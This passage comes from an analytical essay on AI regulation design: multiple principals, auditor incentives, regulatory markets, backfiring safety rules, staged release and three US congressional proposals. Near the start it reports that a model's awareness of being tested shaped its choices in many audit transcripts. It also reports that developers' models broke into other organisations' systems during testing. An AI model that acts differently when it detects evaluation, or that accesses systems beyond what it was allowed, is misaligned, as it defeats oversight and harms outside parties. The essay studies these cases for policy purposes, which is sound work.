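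Anthropic's own figure is closer to what a regulator would want to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

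None of this is evidence that Anthropic is tuning its models to pass inspections. A model could learn to recognise tests by becoming more capable, and under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic also published the awareness figures itself. But a regulator faces much the same measurement problem whether the developer intended it or not.

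### Activities outside a rule's scope

A developer can also avoid a duty by arranging its work so that the duty doesn't apply. Suppose a regulator starts checking weight security 70% of the time, which raises the expected fine to 7. Complying costs 6, but moving the work to a company or country outside the regulator's reach costs only 3, so the developer would move it. More frequent checks lead to compliance only if moving the work costs more than complying.

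Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during testing. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the office's powers.

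Their argument has some support. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market. On this reading, a company has no duties under the Act for a model it is still testing, even if the tests are dangerous.

One possible reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company has reached the real world, even if its developer never planned a test there. Another is that Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce severe risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, which would be odd if everything before release were exempt. The lawyers could answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, but then also covers how the provider developed it.

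If the lawyers are right, the gap is serious. A regulator allowed to act only after release could not respond to accidents during testing, when a developer knows least about what its model can do. It also could not act while a company used its most capable model internally for months before selling it. The AI Safety Index's reviewers have already recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

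The incidents are not examples of evasion. Every careful developer tests models before releasing them, and neither company appears to have chosen the timing to escape the AI Act. The White House commitments had a similar gap from the start. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised nothing about its current models.

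### Innocent explanations

A company may meet some duties and not others because it doesn't know what a duty requires, not because it has calculated what it could get away with. Wang and colleagues' two scorers read the same commitments and evidence but disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores before discussing them. One promise was simply to protect children, and Meta received the point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. If careful researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, a company's lawyers and engineers may well disagree too.

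Some commitments make little sense for the companies that accepted them. The White House asked all 16 companies, including some that mostly did not develop models, to protect model weights. If one of those companies scores zero on this commitment, that is more because the commitment didn't suit it than because it broke a promise.

A company that skips a duty may also have sensible priorities. Suppose the security measures that cost 6 would prevent only 3 in expected harm. Neglecting them would break the rule but leave society better off, especially if the developer spent the money on something more useful. If the measures would prevent 30 in harm, neglecting them would leave society much worse off. The developer behaves the same way in both cases, so evidence that it skipped a duty does not show whether the duty was worthwhile.

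Rushed testing is harder to classify as selective compliance. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some safety testers were getting far less time to study models before release. A developer can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model without saying how many days they had, which would be doing only the visible part of the job. But the cost of computing power and the pace of development were also putting pressure on testers, and a hurried developer may have cut its own staff's time just as much. Even then, the hurry may come from customers and investors.

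Some of the evidence counts against the idea that developers carefully calculate which commitments to keep. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study and earned points for demanding work, such as testing for every named risk and giving the government access to its models. Yet it missed points for describing its main model's limitations and appropriate uses, which takes little effort and which most of the other companies did. A developer that weighed every duty by effort and chance of detection would be unlikely to miss those points. An oversight by OpenAI or a strict reading by the scorers seems more likely.

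The best way to separate these explanations would be to observe how companies respond when the chance of detection changes but the cost of complying does not. The rush to publish frameworks before the legal deadlines is some evidence that enforcement matters, but companies that wanted to comply anyway would also have aimed for those deadlines. California's and New York's laws allow a better test because they require some safety practices and leave others voluntary. If the largest developers improve only on the required practices, enforcement is probably driving their behaviour. If they also get worse at the voluntary ones, as Lu found nursing homes did on unpublished measures of care, part of the improvement will have come from taking effort away from safety work that the laws do not cover.

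## How the design of oversight changes whose goals prevail

Better enforcement of one safety duty can draw a developer's effort away from another. A legislature can also change who rewards the developer, what they may reward and who checks the results, without changing the fines. The examples below use the same invented numbers as before, so they show how each change works, but not how large its effect would be at a real company.

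### Limits on what each principal may reward

With three separate principals, the developer put 0.44 of effort into capability and 0.12 into safety, partly because customers and investors each penalised it 0.26 per unit of measured safety. Suppose a law ends this by letting the regulator reward or penalise only safety results, and customers and investors only capability results. The regulator still values only safety, at 1 per unit, and customers and investors still value only capability, at 0.5 per unit each.

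Each principal now chooses a single rate. If the regulator raises its rate slightly, the developer's safety effort rises by 16/15 of the increase, a figure that comes from inverting the cost matrix K. A unit of safety effort is worth 1 to the regulator, which already pays s₂ for it, so each extra unit brings a gain of 1 − s₂. Steeper rewards also expose the developer to more risk, and the compensation it wants grows in proportion to s₂. The regulator stops where the two are equal:

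(16/15)(1 − s₂) = s₂, so s₂ = 0.52.

Customers and investors each pay half of s₁, the total rate for capability. Capability results are less noisy, so the compensation for risk is only a quarter as large:

(16/15)(½ − ½s₁) = ¼s₁, so s₁ = 0.68.

At these rates the developer puts 0.59 into capability and 0.37 into safety. The joint surplus rises from 0.39 to 0.47, almost exactly what a single principal would achieve. Safety effort is slightly higher than under a single principal because the regulator, unlike a single principal, doesn't mind that safety work takes effort away from capability.

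| Arrangement | Effort on capability | Effort on safety | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three principals, no limits | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Three principals, all limited | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Three principals, only the regulator limited | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| All limited, but two regulators that value safety at 0.5 each | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| One principal that values both | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

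If only the regulator obeys the limit, safety effort falls below its original level, because the regulator can no longer deduct anything for capability while customers and investors still deduct for safety. The limits also don't stop principals from free-riding on others that reward the same task. For example, two regulators that share responsibility for safety get about half as much safety as a single regulator would.

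Unfortunately, the regulator is also the easiest principal to limit. A statute can restrict it to considering only safety, and courts can enforce that. But the law can't stop customers from preferring a model that refuses fewer requests, and a refusal is both a result of safety work and a loss of capability. A court could strike down an investor's contract to repay a developer's fines, but it could hardly stop the investor from compensating the developer with easier terms in the next funding round.

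Limiting what the developer takes into account may be more practical than policing investors. California's terms for OpenAI forbid directors to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. If the directors obey, investors' deductions no longer affect those decisions.

### Principals that work together

Merging customers and investors into one principal also reduces the damage when nobody faces any limits. Effort would then be 0.52 on capability and 0.18 on safety, with a surplus of 0.44. But if the limits were already in place, the same merger would reduce safety effort from 0.37 to 0.33, because customers and investors would stop free-riding on each other's rewards for capability, and their stronger reward would draw effort away from safety.

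Principals can also gain by sharing what they observe. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) studies principals that each hire the same agent for a separate job, then pool the results and write one joint contract. The agent cares only about its average earnings, and the principals can't charge it for bad results.

Suppose several governments each pay a developer to test a model in their own language. Careful testing costs the developer 1 per language and succeeds 80% of the time, while careless testing costs nothing and succeeds 40% of the time. A government acting alone has to offer a bonus of 2.5 for success to make careful testing worthwhile, so it pays 2 on average for work that costs 1. Two governments can instead offer a single bonus of about 4.17, payable only if both tests succeed. The average payment then falls to 1.33 per test, because a careless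 developer is unlikely to get lucky on both. With three governments it is 1.14, and with k governments it is 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

Bhaskar and colleagues proved that if the agent has n possible actions in each job, two identical principals can gain almost n times as much together as they would separately, and no number of principals can gain more than n times as much. With enough identical principals, almost all the value of the agent's work goes to them, so a developer in the agent's position would have good reason to oppose such an arrangement.

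Governments differ, however, and finding the best joint contract for principals that differ is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. This holds even if each job has only three possible actions and three results. Limited cooperation may be enough. If each principal lets its payments vary by a small percentage according to the others' results, the gains can be as large as with full cooperation, but they stay small if the payments can vary only by a small fixed amount.

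These results don't directly apply to common agency, where one action affects every principal. A developer usually trains one model for all its markets, so governments that pooled their tests would have several measurements of the same work. Pooling should still help if the tests are independent, but this is an inference. It adds nothing when each principal pays a constant rate per unit of results, as in the three-principal example. In that example, merging the principals helps because they stop working against each other.

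Merging principals can reduce the surplus if the merged principal values only one goal. If a single principal controlled all the rewards and valued only capability, at 1 per unit, the developer would put 0.80 into capability and nothing into safety. With safety counted at its full value, the surplus would be 0.40, less than the 0.44 from two separate principals, one of which wants only safety. This is consistent with Costa, Ferreira and Moreira's finding about biased principals, which Carrasco cites.

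Carrasco's own model, in which neither regulator is biased against the other's project, supports separation even more strongly. The first-best cost targets exactly satisfy the model's equilibrium equation for two regulators, because neither regulator gains by relaxing its target when the firm can move effort to the other project. This result depends on the firm finding the two kinds of work perfectly interchangeable, and capability research and safety research are not.

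### An intermediary between principals and developer

Principals that can't merge could still act through a third party. Bernheim and Whinston suggested that each principal pay a risk-neutral intermediary according to the results, and that the intermediary alone write a contract with the agent. This is one of the cases where separate principals do as well as cooperating ones, because the party they pay doesn't mind risk. The agent still wants compensation for risk, but the intermediary counts it only once.

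Their other suggestion was a "principals' principal", which pays the principals and never deals with the agent. After each result, it gives principal i

q − qᵢ − ((J − 1)/J)y*,

plus or minus a fixed sum. Here q is what the result is worth to all J principals, qᵢ is what it is worth to principal i, and y* is what cooperating principals would pay the agent. Each principal thus receives the others' gains as well as its own. If the others each pay the agent their share of y*, principal i is left with the joint value minus the agent's total pay, so it wants exactly what the group wants.

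Both arrangements fail if a party that is supposed to be kept from dealing with the agent can still do so. If customers could also make private offers to the agent, they could cancel part of the intermediary's contract, and the deductions for safety would return. A principals' principal that also paid the agent would be one more principal. Bernheim and Whinston showed that payments among principals change nothing when all of them can deal with the agent directly.

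An AI developer's customers can't deal with it only through an intermediary, because they are buying its product. Governments could do so more easily. Several could fund one testing body and give it sole authority over rewards and penalties for safety. Each government would then have to give up its own fines, and probably few would agree to that.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a different kind of intermediary, the licensed private regulator. (Clark works for Anthropic.) Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government checked their results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

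Hadfield and Clark sketch how this could work for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. A government would announce a date by which developers of advanced models had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would then judge whether each company's methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. The group would start with that general principle and add more specific measures as it learned.

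One private regulator could hold licences from several countries. In another example, seven private regulators check facial recognition software in three different ways, and each country accepts only the methods it trusts. A software company can then choose a regulator whose licences cover the markets it wants to enter. This could reduce the duplicated work that several governments impose on a developer, although each government would still set its own goals.

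Under regulatory markets, the developer pays the intermediary and can replace it, whereas in Bernheim and Whinston's remedy the principals pay it. Customers and investors also keep dealing with the developer directly. The proposal might therefore produce better tests without doing much about the conflict between principals.

Hadfield and Clark warn that a private regulator may try to win business by helping its clients cheat, so the government has to check results and be willing to revoke licences. As examples of failed oversight, they cite credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's 737 MAX, for which the US Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded oversight proved inadequate. They also warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. With nine developers and five private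 regulators, the average regulator would have fewer than two clients, and losing one could put it out of business.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay the people who check them. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked again. The other plants kept the existing system for comparison.

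Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. Auditors in the reformed system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that should have failed. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) also reports that the plants reduced their pollution. This result matters most, because better reports would be of little use if the plants went on polluting as before. The reform changed several things together, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

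Who pays an auditor could affect whether it reports honestly. Suppose an auditor earns 10 from a client and has an 80% chance of losing that client if it reports a violation. Honesty then costs the auditor 8 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor 100, lying costs only 5 on average, so the auditor lies. If a central pool pays the auditor and assigns the work, an honest report no longer loses any business, and even a 5% chance of discovery makes honesty more profitable than lying.

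AI developers may soon be in a similar position to the plants under the old system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have a reason to please it. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have the same reason, though the threat of losing their licence would weigh against it.

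Copying the Gujarat reform would be harder in AI. A pollution reading can be checked by measuring the chimney again with another instrument, but a model may behave differently when it appears to detect a test, and experts disagree about which tests matter. Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors that developers can trust with their secrets. A central pool of fees from developers would be easier to set up, and a public body could choose the auditors and recheck some of their work.

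### Rules for the wrong company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which a weak safety rule that applies only to application companies can make the final product less safe. In the simplest version, a developer builds a general model to some level of safety, and a specialist company, such as the maker of a medical chatbot, then adds more safety. The two companies share revenue, which rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

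Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety level and the companies split it equally. Without rules, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. If the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, slightly less than it already does, the developer can stop all of its safety work, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, and the specialist loses almost all its profit.

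The table extends this example, using the same equations and an equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
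| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A very low minimum has no effect. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, reducing safety by up to about a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer, but the specialist does nearly all of the work. Laufer and colleagues proved that for every split of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule backfires. They also found that rules can backfire when the companies negotiate the split after learning the rule.

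Rules for both companies can double the product's safety and raise each company's profit, because they enforce a promise that neither company could otherwise trust the other to keep. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation, though a company might also ask for rules because its rivals would find them harder to meet.

The gain in profit depends on customers paying for every improvement in safety. Customers don't pay for improvements that protect only other people, so rules against those harms would probably cost both companies money. The regulator also needs to be able to measure the safety of a general model before anybody has built a product on it. If it can't, it may be able to regulate only the specialist, and it would then have to set the minimum level of safety above what the market already provides.

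### Limited release before approval

The timing of regulation also matters. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies a developer that expects less harm from its product than the rest of society expects. The developer can sell to everybody immediately, or test the product on a limited number of users and then decide whether to sell it widely.

Suppose a full release would earn the developer 10. The public expects it to cause 20 in harm, but the developer expects only 5. If the law makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay 5 and releases the product. Liability would have prevented the release if the developer had also expected 20 in harm. It deters even less when the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

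The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That can prevent a bad full release, but it doesn't lead to a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects good news from a trial and wants to include too many people. To correct for this, the government would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

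Guerreiro and colleagues found that a two-stage rule gives the best possible outcome in their model. The regulator either allows a full release at once or sets a maximum number of users for a trial. After the trial, it approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer at least as optimistic as the public will want to reach the maximum.

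If a trial with κ users is certain to reveal the harm, and one with μ users reveals it with probability (μ/κ)^α, the best trial has

μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

users, up to a limit of κ. N is the population, and α is between 0 and 1. Λ compares the expected benefit per person of learning the truth with the expected net harm from each user in the trial. If α is ½ and ΛN/κ is 1, the regulator should allow a quarter of κ, which gives an even chance of learning about the harm. A developer whose optimism made Λ seem 60% larger would want 64% of κ.

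Like a ban, the user limit applies no matter how much customers and investors would pay for an early release. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing a product ends its harm. That is doubtful for AI, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and a single user could do great damage during a trial. A small trial may also miss rare kinds of misuse. The researchers treat expert red-teaming as another form of trial, and it suits these dangers better than a sample of ordinary customers. They also assume the regulator's expectations are correct. An overly pessimistic regulator would block useful products, and a captured one would approve bad ones.

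### Users who judge the regulator

All these designs need a regulator that does its job, and regulators respond to incentives too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three large groups whose members copy whatever works well for others in their group. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI.

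In the basic version, enforcement costs a regulator money and earns it none. Users can't distinguish a diligent regulator from a lazy one, so both receive the same funding. Regulators stop enforcing, and then developers stop complying, however severe the punishment would be. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it is of some use to them, and avoid it if it would harm them.

A government could pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This helps at first, but once most developers comply, regulators earn few rewards and stop checking, so unsafe developers return. In some of the simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

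The model works better when users adopt AI only if its regulator has a good record. If a fraction x of users behave this way and all developers comply, a regulator gains

b_R·x − c_R

by enforcing the rules, where b_R is the funding that comes with adoption and c_R is the cost of enforcement. In the simulations b_R is 4. If c_R is 0.5, regulators gain from enforcement as soon as more than an eighth of users are this discerning, and most of the population can end up with safe AI that users trust. If c_R is 5, enforcement costs more than it could ever bring in, and discerning users can't make it worthwhile.

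Discerning users can even reduce adoption when enforcement is expensive, because they refuse unsafe AI that would still have benefited them somewhat. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments invest in their own capacity to assess AI and subsidise organisations that make assessment more effective. If tests were cheaper, regulators would use them more, and users would then have better grounds for trust.

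It is hard to say how many users could judge a regulator. Researchers needed years of confidential bank ratings to establish that federal supervisors were stricter than state ones, and few bank customers could have noticed the difference. Insurers and large businesses that buy AI could probably judge better. But users protect themselves first, so they may not object to a weak regulator that approves an AI system useful to them and dangerous to others. Nobody appears to have tested the model's predictions on actual AI users and regulators.

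### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, the US Congress had passed none of the three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Closest design |
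|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards; the least prescriptive of the three | Evaluation, with the power to block in reserve |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval before full release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Auditors the developer doesn't choose; weaker rewards for capability |

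The MONITOR Act would give the regulator the most power over customers and investors, because a developer could not release a model without its approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. But a government might use that power to get things unrelated to safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that part of a government may want fewer restrictions on a model. A law that allowed the regulator to refuse approval only on safety grounds would be one of the few limits on a principal that courts could readily enforce.

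The SAFE AI Act combines more of the designs. Its liability rule would let people who never bought anything from a developer impose a cost on it, which would make some of them principals. Guerreiro and colleagues' objection still applies, because an optimistic developer will underestimate what it may have to pay. The Act's possible limits on capability growth resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward for a task that competes with one nobody can measure. The evaluators would not depend on the developer for their jobs, but they may come to see things its way because they would work inside the company every day.

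The FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most freedom. It could adapt quickly as tests improve, and it would not set a minimum standard so low that the standard backfired. But without binding standards, a developer could more easily do the visible parts of safety work and neglect the rest, unless it thought the regulator was likely to block its model.

None of the proposals reduces the number of principals. A new federal regulator would join the states, and each regulator might leave expensive investigations to the others. But a state with strong laws could still act if the federal regulator were weak or captured, which is an argument for accepting some duplication.

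Capture can happen before a law passes as well as afterwards. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Hashim concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The company may instead have believed that only a weaker bill could pass, but a developer that helps write the rules partly chooses its own incentives.

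All three proposals would also be expensive. Guerreiro and colleagues expect that global trials and approval would need large public investment in computing power and expertise, and the regulator would have to compete with developers for the same staff. If Congress created the duty to evaluate models without funding it, the regulator would be like the regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' model for whom enforcement costs more than it brings in.

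Speed may be the hardest problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, whereas OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months. Congress is also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.
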